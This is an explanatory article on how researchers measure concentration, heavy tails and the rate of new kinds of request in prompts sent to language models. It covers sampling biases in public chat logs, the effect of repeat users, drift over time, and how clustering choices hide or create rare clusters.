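# Measuring heavy tails and novelty rates in the prompts sent to language models

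## What is measured, and what it is meant to show

People and other programs send many kinds of request to a language model in public use. Some kinds, such as help with a faulty program or a draft email, arrive all day, while others turn up once in a sample of thousands. Researchers at AI companies and universities collect a sample of requests, sort them into kinds and count how often each kind occurs. From the counts, they also estimate the probability that the next request will be of a kind not in the sample. Most of the statistical methods are older than language models. Berend and Kontorovich (2011), in *The Missing Mass Problem*, give fish in a pond and words in a text as examples of the same problem, and they credit Alan Turing's wartime work on the Enigma cipher with the best-known estimators.

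### Why anyone measures this

Developers shape a model's behaviour with written rules and training examples. OpenAI publishes its rules in a document called the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the document contains hard rules that neither users nor the companies building on the model can override, and a larger set of defaults that apply where nobody has stated a preference. For grey areas, it lists considerations to weigh. It also includes short worked examples, usually with one acceptable and one unacceptable answer to the same prompt. OpenAI keeps these examples few and often picks difficult prompts near a boundary.

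The argument that requests are too varied starts from the limits of these tools. OpenAI writes that some situations are so unusual that they appear only when a model is used at large scale, so training will always miss some of them. The company compares the Model Spec to a written constitution, which cannot anticipate every case and needs later rulings to supplement it. A model may also give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently in situations unlike those it trained on.

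*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, starts from the same premise but reaches a different conclusion. Because rules often fail to anticipate every situation, Anthropic generally prefers to cultivate judgment, and it reserves strict rules for cases such as those where a mistake would have severe consequences. OpenAI puts more weight on explicit policies that people can read, dispute and revise, though it too doubts that rules can capture everything that matters. Both companies take the variety of requests for granted. Their arguments don't need an exact figure, but how much weight they deserve depends on how often requests fall into gaps in the rules, because a gap that affects one request in ten calls for a different remedy from one that affects one in ten million.

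On the practical side, measurement can help find problems that tests before release miss. *Clio*, by Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, describes a system that Anthropic built to sort Claude conversations into clusters without people reading them. The paper points out that tests before release can only find problems that somebody thought to look for. When Anthropic released a model in October 2024 that could operate a computer desktop, its staff ran Clio on a large sample of the conversations to look for uses and harms that nobody had predicted. But because Clio finds patterns shared by many conversations, it does not help find a single case of extreme misuse, however serious.

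### Three claims that people run together

"Long tail" can refer to the concentration of traffic, the arrival of new kinds of request, or situations nobody prepared the model for. These are separate claims, and each needs its own evidence.

Concentration means that a small number of kinds account for a large share of traffic. In *Investigating Thematic Patterns and User Preferences in LLM Interactions using BERTopic* (2025), the ten largest topics hold over 78% of the prompts that the method could classify, which excludes about 24,000 outliers. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, found much less concentration in prompts from a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The largest of their 600 clusters held about 1% of the prompts, and the sizes of the others quickly fell below 0.5%. Different samples may explain part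 of the gap. But merging 600 narrow clusters into a few broad topics would also make the same prompts look more concentrated, so neither figure means much unless one knows how finely the researchers divided the prompts.

The novelty claim is that new kinds of request keep appearing as more requests arrive. Concentration neither implies this nor rules it out. If an analyst sorts every request into ten fixed categories, one of which is "other", two categories may hold nearly all the traffic, but an eleventh can never appear. If half of all requests ask for the same sort of bug fix and each of the rest is unlike any request before it, the traffic is heavily concentrated, but on average every second request is the first of a new kind.

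Neither claim establishes that a model meets *uncovered situations*, meaning requests for which the developer's rules and examples do not settle the right response. A first-ever request for a sonnet about a water meter may be new under a fine enough sorting, but ordinary guidance on creative writing covers it. A familiar kind of request can also be uncovered. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who must address a company board in 30 minutes and wants one paragraph promising that a move to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats. Short business writing is familiar, but it is hard to decide whether the model should write a guarantee that it has no grounds to give.

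Zhang and colleagues provide direct evidence that written rules have gaps. They had language models write more than 300,000 queries, each forcing a choice between two values, such as responsible creativity and moral instruction. They put the queries to twelve models and scored how strongly each answer favoured either value. Most of the models diverged substantially on more than 70,000 queries. The researchers then had three models judge the answers of five OpenAI models against the Model Spec. All five answers failed on 1.1% of a random sample of 1,000 queries, and on 5.1% of the queries where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly with one another. When the researchers read such cases, they found principles that contradict each other and wording open to several interpretations. The judges agreed with one another only moderately, so some of the failures depend on how one reads the rules.

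These percentages are not rates for real traffic, because the researchers designed every query to create a conflict. Askell and colleagues state that the vast majority of Claude's interactions are everyday tasks, such as coding and writing, in which no fundamental conflict arises. But Tamkin and colleagues report that users send millions of messages a day, so even a very low rate can produce many cases. If one message in 100,000 raised an unsettled question, a million messages would contain about ten such questions. Researchers cannot estimate the real rate from invented conflicts, which is one reason to study samples of actual requests.

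### When is a request new?

A *request* is what a user or program asks of a model in one conversation or call, and the *prompt* is its text. *Traffic* is the stream of requests that a deployed model receives. To count kinds of request, an analyst needs a *partition*, a rule that assigns every request to exactly one kind, such as a clustering algorithm or a fixed list of categories. Each kind is a *cluster*, and the partition's *resolution* is how finely it divides requests, from many narrow clusters to a few broad ones.

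Tamkin and colleagues show how much depends on how finely conversations are grouped. They sorted conversations from WildChat, a public collection of exchanges with OpenAI's GPT models, into clusters at three levels of detail. Four of their examples appear below, with shortened requests and cluster names.

| Request | Narrow cluster | Intermediate cluster | Broad cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name concepts that are real epistemologically but not metaphysically | Deep philosophical and existential questions | Philosophical concepts | Explaining concepts and solving problems across fields |
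| Reduce the load on a graphics processor while fine-tuning a language model | Guidance on developing large language models | Machine learning algorithms and models | Explaining concepts and solving problems across fields |
| Explain why a Roblox crew would want ranked matches when top crews are online | Competitive gaming strategies and rankings | Competitive gaming and sports business | Media content and entertainment |
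| Make a father character in a Minecraft mod | Video game development | Game development, design and gameplay | Video game development |

Suppose the four requests arrive in this order and nothing came before them. Under the narrow clusters, all four are new. Under the broad clusters, the second is not new, because it falls in the same cluster as the philosophy question before it. The same stream therefore contains four kinds of request at the narrow resolution and three at the broad one.

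A rate of new kinds has meaning only relative to a particular partition of the requests, and choosing a partition involves more than choosing its resolution. At the broadest level, Clio placed metaphysics and graphics processors together and put the two questions about video games in separate clusters. If an analyst instead divided the same requests into "video games" and "everything else", there would be two kinds, and the second and fourth requests would not be new. If exact wording defined a kind, nearly every request longer than a greeting would be new. Only the first request would be new if one cluster held everything. According to Tamkin and colleagues, types of conversation form a continuum rather than well-separated groups, and the analyst sets the number of clusters to suit the size of the dataset.

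Many published clusterings leave some requests without a kind, so they are not strict partitions. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real users' exchanges with coding assistants, 20 clusters cover 47.6% of the prompts in the analysis. The clustering algorithm labeled the other 32,835 prompts as noise. One could count those prompts as a single miscellaneous kind, as 32,835 kinds with one member each, or as something in between. That choice greatly changes the number of kinds, and so the rate at which new ones appear.

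### Terms for the counts

Once every request has a cluster, the analyst can rank the clusters from most to least common and plot their frequencies in that order as a *rank-frequency curve*. The curve usually starts high and falls to the right. The distribution has a *heavy tail* if the many rare clusters together hold a substantial share of traffic. A distribution with a thousand rare clusters still has a light tail if those clusters together hold only 0.1% of requests.

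A *singleton* is a cluster that contains only one prompt from the sample. Some methods exclude singletons from the start. Chiang and colleagues, for example, set a minimum cluster size of 32 prompts, so their 600 clusters can show that prompts are diverse but not how many kinds of prompt occurred only once.

Singletons matter because they carry information about the clusters that the sample missed. The total probability of all clusters not yet seen is the *missing mass*. If p<sub>j</sub> is the probability that a request belongs to cluster j, and N<sub>j</sub> is the number of requests from that cluster in the sample, then

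missing mass = the sum of p<sub>j</sub> over all clusters j with N<sub>j</sub> = 0.

The novelty rate is the chance that the next request belongs to a cluster that is not in the sample, provided the request comes from the same traffic as the sample.

Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026) give a small example in *Rarity of Singletons Matters*. They asked a language model fifteen times which oil producer is a close ally of the United States, and grouped the answers into clusters by meaning. The items are answers, not requests, but the counting works the same way. Saudi Arabia came up eight times, Iran and Kuwait twice each, and Russia, Qatar and Iraq once each, which makes six clusters and three singletons. For the example, the researchers assigned every cluster a true probability. The probabilities of the six clusters in the sample add up to 0.79, so the missing mass is 0.21, which the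 researchers spread over 21 unseen meanings with a probability of 0.01 each.

Missing mass is thus a probability, not a number of clusters. If each of the 21 unseen meanings had a probability of 0.001, the number of unseen clusters would be the same, but the missing mass would be only 0.021. In real traffic nobody knows the true probabilities, and a cluster that never occurred has no count from which to estimate its probability. Estimates of missing mass therefore rely mainly on the singletons, and Vipulanandan and colleagues warn that in small samples modest chance fluctuations can change these estimates substantially.

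A *discovery curve* plots the number of distinct clusters seen against the number of requests sampled. Its slope over a stretch of requests is the *cluster novelty rate*, the share of those requests that open a new cluster. Where the curve is nearly flat, almost every request joins a cluster already seen. The missing mass is the probability that the next request will open a new cluster.

### A numerical example

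All the later calculations use one invented sample of 10,000 requests, which fall into 2,000 clusters under a fixed partition. Of these clusters, 1,200 contain one request, 240 contain two and 112 contain three. The remaining 448 contain four or more.

| Occurrences of the cluster in the sample | Number of clusters | Requests in those clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| 2 | 240 | 480 |
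| 3 | 112 | 336 |
| 4 or more | 448 | 7,984 |
| Total | 2,000 | 10,000 |

### From a sample to a claim

The analyst first chooses a sample of traffic, which determines whose requests are counted, then chooses a partition and sorts the sample into clusters. The analyst can then calculate how much of the traffic the largest clusters hold and test whether the rank-frequency curve follows a power law, meaning that frequency falls as a fixed power of rank.

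Novelty needs separate calculations. One approach measures, without clusters, how often a prompt has no close match among earlier prompts. Another uses the singletons and the discovery curve to estimate how often new clusters appear, and further formulas project the curve beyond the requests already collected. An error in the sample or the partition affects all of these results. The last step is to compare requests from unfamiliar clusters with the developer's rules and training examples, because a count of clusters alone does not show whether they determine how the model should respond.

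## The traffic sample: who is in it and what is left out

Companies that run language models keep records of the prompts they receive, but outsiders can rarely read them. Academic researchers mostly rely on conversations that people agreed to release, often in return for free access to a model. The companies also publish summaries of their own records, and Rutgers University has studied a large panel of volunteers. Each sample leaves out some people and some uses, and a few heavy users can supply much of its content.

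### Public logs

The Allen Institute for AI gathered WildChat through two free chatbots on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data. Visitors needed no account but had to agree twice to let the institute publish what they wrote, according to *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026). The first release holds over a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, about half of them in English. Nobody knows who the visitors were, but Gupta and colleagues guess that they were more technical than the average ChatGPT user. Some may have come because they had little money, lived in a country that had banned ChatGPT, or wanted to try out forbidden material.

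*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) released a million conversations that visitors to the Chatbot Arena website held with 25 models between April and August 2023. Visitors could talk to one model or compare two, and the operators published leaderboards to keep them interested. Gupta and colleagues suspect that this game-like setting changes what people ask. Zheng and colleagues sorted a sample of the prompts into 20 clusters after dropping those shorter than 32 characters or longer than 1,536, so the counts exclude bare greetings and long pasted documents. Two of the clusters contained many near-identical prompts, which scripts may have submitted in bulk. Zheng and colleagues warn that the topic shares in their sample might not match real use.

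Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, measured how far a public log can differ from an ordinary product's traffic. They compared WildChat-4.8M, a later and larger release, with 2024 conversations on Bing Copilot, the chatbot in Microsoft's search engine. A language model assigned each conversation to one of thirty subjects. The table gives the shares of some of these subjects among light users (those active on ten days or fewer).

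| Subject | Bing Copilot | WildChat-4.8M |
|---|---|---|
| Creative writing and editing | 3.5% | 21.6% |
| Programming and scripting | 5.1% | 14.5% |
| Computers and electronics | 9.5% | 2.9% |
| Home and car | 4.9% | 1.2% |
| Travel and tourism | 3.2% | 0.6% |

WildChat looks most like the traffic of Copilot's heaviest users, those active on 26 days or more. Hicke and Tomlinson compared the topics of conversations using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. The divergence between WildChat and Copilot was 0.28 for light Copilot users and 0.19 for heavy ones. Copilot is not a neutral standard either, since simple factual questions made up 62.4% of its conversations early in the study period, as one might expect from a chatbot attached to a search engine.

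Much of the traffic in WildChat also looks automated. Hicke and Tomlinson found that 39% of the conversations in the release begin with a template, which they defined as a 500-character opening shared by at least 100 conversations. The most common template, which tells the model to play a chatty character in a group for the game Blockman Go, appears in 200,698 conversations. Nearly all the most common templates arrived in bursts after September 2024, so the researchers excluded data after that month from their main analysis.

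Whether to exclude templates depends on the question. Programs send part of the traffic that any deployed model receives, so a developer measuring how often each kind of request occurs should include templates. But 200,000 copies of one template may reflect a single operator's decision to run a script, so they are weak evidence about how varied people's requests are.

For *SHARECHAT*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) collected 142,808 conversations that users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity had made public through a link. They argue that people who know in advance that researchers will read their words may behave more respectably than they do in private, and that collecting links shared afterwards avoids this. But OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 2.9% of user messages as toxic in the shared conversations, compared with 6.05% in WildChat, where people had consented in advance.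 One plausible reason is that people don't publish conversations that would embarrass them, which would be a selection effect of its own.

The mix of requests in the shared links also depends heavily on the product. On Perplexity, which is marketed as a search tool, 63.3% of requests were for information, compared with 34.2% on ChatGPT.

### Company samples and a volunteer panel

A company can sample from all of its users, which removes the bias towards people who visit free research websites. OpenAI randomly samples 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from each month, and its public dataset covers 1.8 million. Software removes personal details from each message and detaches it from the user's account before a language model classifies it. This protects users but makes it hard to tell whether two messages came from the same person.

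The results of a random sample depend on whether the company samples messages or conversations. In an earlier study, OpenAI picked conversations at random and then took one message from each. It now gives every message an equal chance of being picked, and it notes that some of the reported shares differ as a result. Suppose one person sends 50 messages about a program in one conversation, while 50 others each send a single message about a recipe. Programming is half of the traffic when the analyst samples messages, but only 1 in 51, or about 2%, when the analyst samples conversations.

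The difference grows as people hand longer tasks to models. In its June 2026 Economic Index, Anthropic reports that a typical conversation that produces a blog post takes 13 rounds in its chat and Cowork products. A typical session that produces a blog post in Claude Code, its tool for programmers, contains one human prompt. Counting human messages would therefore give the chat or Cowork user 13 times the weight of the Claude Code user.

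Anthropic's data cover these products and the requests that other companies' software sends directly to Anthropic, but not requests that reach Claude through an intermediary. The company publishes totals, not conversations, and its Clio system drops small clusters to protect privacy, which removes part of the tail. Gupta and colleagues found no mention of erotic or pornographic content in recent usage reports from OpenAI and Anthropic, although other evidence shows that people use chatbots for it. They acknowledge that the companies may have included it in a broader category. Either way, outsiders can't measure this use from the published totals.

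Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* recruited people instead of sampling a company's records. A panel of 73,852 people in the United States shared their ChatGPT conversations from July 2025 to June 2026. The published figures cover 65,689 adults and 3.4 million conversations, which a language model sorted into 28 subjects. Because the researchers know which conversations belong to the same person, they can measure both how often a subject comes up and how many people ask about it. Health was the main subject of 10.2% of conversations, but 49% of the panel had at least one conversation in which it was a main or secondary subject.

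The panel covers one country and one chatbot. Its members also chose to join, and people who will show researchers a year of their conversations may use ChatGPT differently from those who refuse. Such a panel probably has its largest undercounts on the subjects that people most want to hide.

### A few users, many requests

Gupta and colleagues used a language model to find requests for fiction in the 573,453 English conversations of WildChat's first release. Under a broad definition that includes role-play and erotica, 34% of the conversations contained such requests. But 2% of the users who requested fiction accounted for more than 80% of the fiction conversations. When the researchers kept only one conversation per user, the share of fiction fell to 7.1%.

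Both percentages are correct. The higher one describes the traffic the two chatbots received, and the lower one is closer to what a typical visitor wanted. The higher figure is less useful for planning another service, which may not attract the same few enthusiasts. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026) found that story prompts made up 10.8% of the prompts it classified in the larger WildChat release. It defined stories differently and used a different set of conversations, so heavy users may not account for the whole gap.

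Heavy users also repeat themselves more. Gupta and colleagues grouped each user's near-identical opening prompts and calculated

repetition rate = 1 − (number of prompt groups ÷ number of fiction conversations).

A user whose 100 conversations fall into 15 groups has a repetition rate of 85%. The average rate was 42% among users with at least two fiction conversations, 69% among the 88 most active users, and 85% among the top ten. The most prolific user began nearly the same story, about characters from the video game *Doki Doki Literature Club!*, thousands of times over several months. Another user had more than 900 conversations, over 200 of which involve the actor Matthew Broderick.

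An analyst who clustered these prompts without checking who sent them could find a large, coherent topic about each subject and conclude that many people share the interest, when the topic is coherent because one person wrote the prompts. Counting both the requests and the distinct users in each cluster would reveal such cases.

The other public logs are also uneven. In their WildChat-4.8M data, Hicke and Tomlinson set aside 3,099 internet addresses that had each sent more than 161 conversations or were linked to more than three countries, states or languages. These were 0.17% of all addresses but had sent 677,000 conversations, about 21% of the total. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) reports that in a release of 33,000 Chatbot Arena conversations, only 115 of 13,383 users had voted on 25 or more pairs of answers, and that these 115 averaged 59 different queries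 each. If every query came from a separate conversation, this group of fewer than 1% of users supplied about a fifth of the release.

The number of people using an address is uncertain. People in an office or library may share one, and a person who moves between home and a café will appear under two. Gupta and colleagues merged addresses from the same state when they had sent very similar prompts, which reduced 12,947 addresses to an estimated 10,082 users. This method can wrongly merge strangers who copied the same template. Hicke and Tomlinson removed the busiest addresses because many were probably shared networks, so the 21% does not measure the output of individual people.

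### Why the estimates need independent requests

The usual estimators of missing mass treat a sample as independent draws from a fixed distribution. This assumes that knowing one request's cluster does not help predict the next request's cluster, and that each cluster's probability stays the same throughout.

The estimators need independent draws and a fixed distribution because they use requests already collected as stand-ins for the next one. If a given request in the sample had arrived last, it would have opened a new cluster only if it is a singleton, the sole member of its cluster. Under these two conditions the order of arrival makes no difference, so every request in the sample can stand in for the next one equally well. The proportion of singletons in the sample therefore approximates the chance that the next request opens a new cluster.

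Users who repeat their requests can make the number of singletons understate the chance that a different user will ask for something new. One WildChat user asked thirteen times in a row for a time-travel story about a news editor called Meredith Lexington. At a fine enough resolution, those requests form a cluster of thirteen and add no singletons, although only one person wanted the story. That user's next request may well be a fourteenth version, but a request from a different user with equally particular tastes will probably be new.

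An analyst therefore has to decide whether to predict the next request from the same users or the first request from a new user. For the second, the analyst can count the clusters whose requests all came from one user. In the previous section's invented sample of 10,000 requests, 1,200 clusters contain one request and 240 contain two. If the same person sent both requests in 150 of those 240, at least 1,350 clusters come from a single user each.

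### The design effect

Repeat users also make the estimated share of each cluster less certain, and survey statisticians have a standard formula for this. Let *n* be the number of requests, and suppose that every user sends *m* of them and that requests from different users are independent. Let *r* be the correlation between whether one request falls in a given cluster and whether another request from the same user does. It is 0 if knowing whether one request is in the cluster doesn't help predict whether the other is, and 1 if each user's requests are either all inside the cluster or all outside it.

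If *p* is the cluster's true share, a single request contributes a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), and *n* independent requests would give the estimated share a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. But each user's *m* requests also form *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs, and each pair adds *r* times the variance of a single request. A user's total variance is therefore *m* + *m*(*m* − 1)*r* times that of one request, where independent requests would give *m*. Dividing the first by the second gives

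design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*.

The effective sample size is *n* divided by the design effect. With 20 requests per user and a within-user correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, so a million requests provide about as much information as 208,000 independent ones.

Those million requests come from 50,000 users, and adding users would increase the effective sample size much more than collecting more requests from each one. If each user sent 40 requests instead of 20, the analyst would have two million requests, but the effective sample size would rise only to about 227,000. It could never exceed 250,000, however many requests the same users sent. Doubling the number of users instead would raise it to about 417,000.

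The formula assumes that all users are equally active, but real users are not. To correct for this, *m* should be the sum of the squares of the users' request counts, divided by *n*. This is the average number of requests sent by the user who sent a randomly chosen request, and heavy users dominate it. Suppose the same 50,000 users still send a million requests, but 2% of them send 80%, as in WildChat's fiction. A thousand users then send 800 requests each, and the others send about four each. The plain average is still 20, but the corrected *m* is about 641. With *r* at 0.2, the design effect is 129 and the effective sample size is about 7,750.

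The average number of conversations per user, which one can work out from published totals, therefore reveals little about this problem.

| Collection | Conversations | Users | Average per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena release | 33,000 | 13,383 | 2.5 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 1,000,000 | 210,479 | 4.8 |
| WildChat-4.8M | 3,199,860 | 1,833,730 | 1.7 |
| State of the Prompt | 3.4 million | 65,689 | 52 |

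In LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, a "user" is an IP address. WildChat has the lowest average in the table, although 0.17% of its addresses produced a fifth of its conversations.

The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption for the example, and the actual value varies by cluster. There is good evidence that it is often above zero. Gârbacea and colleagues compared the topics of the 115 active Arena users and found that one kept returning to history and government, while another covered more than 20 topics. *r* may be far above 0.2 for a cluster that one user dominates, such as the Meredith Lexington stories.

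Repeat users distort estimates most in the tail, where clusters are small. For a cluster that holds 10% of traffic, an effective sample of 7,750 still gives a standard error of about a third of a percentage point. If a cluster holds one request in 100,000, a million independent requests would contain about ten examples, but a sample with these heavy users might contain none, or hundreds from one person.

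No design effect corrects for who is missing. A million independent requests from visitors to Hugging Face would still describe visitors to Hugging Face.

### Change over the day, the week and the year

The assumption of a fixed distribution also fails, because the mix of prompts can change within hours. Earlier editions of Anthropic's Economic Index each sampled seven days of traffic. The June 2026 edition samples continuously and shows regular cycles. Personal uses rise from about 35% of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. Recipe requests are 2.3 times as common at 6 p.m. as on average, and requests for sleep advice peak at around 5 a.m.

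Other changes follow the calendar. On 14 April, the day before the US tax filing deadline, tax requests were eight times as common as on an average day in May. They stayed about as high on the 15th and fell sharply on the 16th. Rutgers University found that questions about schoolwork climb in late August, dip at Thanksgiving and fall by half over the winter break, and that sports questions rise around big games.

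Some changes in traffic don't reverse. Over six months in 2024, simple factual questions fell from 62.4% to 49.2% of Copilot conversations, while requests to write or edit something rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. Hicke and Tomlinson found that individual users had barely changed their habits. The shift came mainly from new users, who behaved differently from earlier ones, so a study that followed the same people throughout would have missed most of it.

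A sample from one full week covers every hour of the day and a weekend, but only one point in the yearly cycle. Tax questions would look rare in a sample from May, but far more common than they are over the year in one from the week of 14 April. The effect is greater for rare kinds of prompt. A narrow tax question that arrives once in a million requests in May might be absent from that month's sample, then arrive several times in a few days the following April. An estimate of missing mass from the May sample would not allow for that rise.

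A week in May also can't contain requests about things that don't exist yet. In the summer of 2023, the user who wrote the Meredith Lexington stories asked for a fake news article in which a new purple milkshake from McDonald's causes mass food poisoning. Gupta and colleagues think a joke then spreading on social media inspired the request. A sample from the previous month would have given no sign that such requests were coming.

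Sampling for a whole year captures the regular cycles, but it estimates only the average rate at which that year's requests are new. The rate tomorrow or during the week of a tax deadline may differ. An analyst who has the dates can calculate the rate for each week and see how much it varies.

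## Sorting requests into clusters

Once the sample is ready, the analyst decides which requests count as the same kind. Hundreds of thousands of prompts are too many to sort by hand, so software does most of the sorting. It usually cleans or summarises each prompt, turns the text into a vector, shortens the vector, groups nearby vectors into clusters and names each cluster. Some studies skip the vectors and have a language model label every request directly, in its own words or from a fixed list. These methods differ most in how they handle rare requests. Some absorb them into larger clusters, some set them aside, and some split one kind into several.

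### Preparing the text

Cleaning can remove more of a sample than any later step. For its topic analysis, *SWE-chat* kept only English prompts, deleted automatic messages and pasted code, and dropped prompts with fewer than 30 or more than 1,500 characters left. It also kept only one copy of each repeated prompt. Of the more than 229,000 prompts in the full collection, about 62,700 reached the clustering step.

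Removing duplicate prompts makes sense for listing topics, but it distorts counts of rare kinds of request. If 50 people send exactly the same prompt, only one copy remains, so a common request can look like a singleton.

The clusters also depend on which text is used. *Investigating Thematic Patterns and User Preferences in LLM Interactions using BERTopic* treated each conversation, including the models' replies, as one document, so its topics partly reflect what the models wrote. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, studied prompts from 135,634 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, by then renamed LMArena. To group prompts by intent rather than shared words, they had a language model write a short English description of each prompt's topic and clustered the descriptions. Because the descriptions are all in one language, a French and a Japanese request for the same recipe can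 fall in the same cluster. But summaries lose detail. If a model reduces a request for a sonnet about a water meter to "poetry writing", the clustering can't show that the request was unusual.

### Turning text into vectors

An *embedding* is a vector that represents a text, placed so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The embeddings in these studies have between 384 and 1,536 numbers each. Researchers often measure closeness by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

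Two texts can have a high cosine similarity without expressing the same idea. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) measured the similarity between language models' answers in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*. The median cosine was about 0.11 for answers to unrelated prompts, and 0.70 to 0.72 for answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt. Much of the similarity therefore came from a shared subject, length and style. The same is probably true of users' prompts, so two requests on one subject may lie close together even if a model should handle them differently.

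No embedding works best on every sample. The BERTopic study tried all-mpnet-base-v2 and rejected it because the resulting topics made little sense, but SWE-chat used the same model.

Many studies then shorten the vectors, because clustering works poorly when points have hundreds of coordinates. The usual tool is UMAP, which links each text to its neighbours and arranges the texts in fewer dimensions so that linked texts stay close. Chiang and colleagues went from 1,536 dimensions to 5, and SWE-chat from 768 to 20. UMAP gives the link from a text to a neighbour the weight

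weight = exp(−max(0, *d* − *ρ*) / *σ*),

where *d* is the distance to that neighbour, *ρ* is the distance to the text's nearest neighbour, and *σ* is a scale that UMAP adjusts for each text.

Subtracting *ρ* affects rare requests. For the nearest neighbour, *d* equals *ρ*, so the weight is exp(0) = 1 however far away that neighbour is. A routine request with its nearest neighbour at distance 0.05 and an odd one with its nearest neighbour at 0.60 both get a full-strength link. UMAP can therefore pull an isolated request towards a group it has little in common with before clustering begins.

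### k-means

To use k-means, the analyst first chooses the number of clusters, *k*. The algorithm places *k* centres among the vectors. It then assigns each vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats these two steps until the assignments stop changing. The algorithm aims to minimize the sum of squared distances between vectors and their centres.

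An analyst who sets the number of clusters to 400 will get 400, whether the sample contains 40 kinds of request or 40,000. Each later request joins the cluster with the nearest centre, however distant, so the number of clusters never grows. Once every cluster has a member, the measured novelty rate is zero whatever requests arrive.

In principle, k-means could give a lone request a centre of its own. It seldom does, and the arithmetic shows why. Take a cluster that consists of two groups with *a* and *b* members, and let *D* be the distance between the groups' average positions. Giving each group its own centre reduces the sum of squared distances by

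*ab* / (*a* + *b*) × *D*².

Suppose a cluster of 1,000 ordinary requests has two equal halves whose centres are 0.2 apart. Splitting it reduces the sum of squared distances to cluster centres by 500 × 500 / 1,000 × 0.04 = 10. Separating one strange request at distance 1 from the centre of a cluster of 1,000 reduces the sum by only 1,000 / 1,001 × 1, or about 1. With one extra centre, the algorithm does better to divide the ordinary requests, although the strange one is five times as far away.

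Analysts usually choose *k* for reasons unrelated to how many kinds of request exist. Jung and colleagues tried values from 100 to 600. Higher values gave more specific clusters but left fewer votes in each, which made it harder to tell whether one model really beat another. They compromised on 400, which gives about 340 comparisons per cluster on average. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, wanted only to check whether prompt topics explained a pattern in the votes, so they divided the same release into 20 topics and then into 50.

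k-means does have the advantage of placing every request in exactly one cluster, so it gives a true partition. If the analyst saves the centres, the same rule can sort next month's traffic, and the two months' shares are comparable. This makes it useful for tracking common requests.

### Density clustering and its noise

HDBSCAN, the algorithm behind several of the published figures, does not need the number of clusters in advance. It looks for crowded regions and leaves sparse ones unassigned. For each text, it first finds the *core distance*, which is the distance to the text's *m*-th nearest neighbour, with *m* chosen by the analyst. A short core distance means that the text lies in a crowded region. The algorithm then replaces the ordinary distance between two texts *a* and *b* with

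mutual reachability distance = max(distance between *a* and *b*, core distance of *a*, core distance of *b*).

This pushes isolated texts further from everything else, so that a few stray points cannot form a bridge between two dense groups.

Next, HDBSCAN links all the texts in a tree that uses the shortest possible links, then cuts the links from longest to shortest, splitting the tree into smaller and smaller pieces. A piece counts as a cluster only if it has at least as many texts as a minimum the analyst sets. HDBSCAN keeps the clusters that persist over a wide range of cutting distances and labels the remaining texts *noise*.

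The minimum cluster size limits how rare a kind of request can be and still appear in the results. Chiang and colleagues set the minimum at 32, so a kind with 31 prompts could not have its own cluster. Their description of the method gives no figure for noise (prompts assigned to no cluster), so their 600 clusters might cover nearly all the prompts or fewer than half.

SWE-chat used a minimum cluster size of 520 prompts, about 0.8% of those that reached this step. This produced 20 clusters of 534 to 4,182 prompts each and left 52.4% of the prompts as noise. SWE-chat attributes the noise to prompts being too diverse to form tight groups. That is probably part of the explanation, but a group of 500 near-identical prompts would also fall below the minimum, so the 52.4% is not an estimate of how many prompts were unusual.

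The BERTopic study also raised the minimum cluster size well above the software's default, to get a short list of broad topics. It ended with 29 topics and left about 24,000 conversations as noise. Even so, three topics have "creative writing" or "creative content" in their descriptions, and two concern Linux. Merging these would lower the count, but the noise could contain any number of other topics.

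Suppose HDBSCAN recovered the 2,000 clusters in the invented sample of 10,000 requests perfectly, except that it had a minimum cluster size of four. It would report the 448 clusters with four or more requests and label the other 2,016 requests, or 20%, as noise. Those requests belong to 1,552 clusters, of which 1,200 are singletons. The novelty estimates need the number of singletons, but an analyst could not recover it from the noise total.

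A fixed minimum cluster size also makes some old kinds of request look new as a sample grows. Under Chiang and colleagues' minimum of 32 prompts, a kind of request that users have already sent 31 times has no cluster, and one more prompt can create one.

An analyst who wants to keep the singletons can use agglomerative clustering instead. It starts with each request in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the closest two clusters until no two are closer than a chosen distance. Requests without close neighbours remain singletons. Their number depends heavily on the chosen distance, but the analyst can at least state that distance and vary it.

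### Names, synonyms and false singletons

HDBSCAN and k-means produce numbered groups, and a language model usually names them. Chiang and colleagues gave GPT-4-Turbo ten prompts from each cluster to name it. If 5% of a cluster's prompts are of another kind, a random sample of ten will contain none of them about 60% of the time (0.95<sup>10</sup>), and the name will not reflect them.

SWE-chat used a model to name each cluster from the 100 prompts that fitted it best, which excludes odd prompts at the edges. The instructions also told the model to ignore particular tools and projects and name a general engineering activity, which can make a cluster sound broader than it is. In one cluster, about debugging version-control metadata, 61% of the prompts came from a single repository belonging to the company that makes the logging tool.

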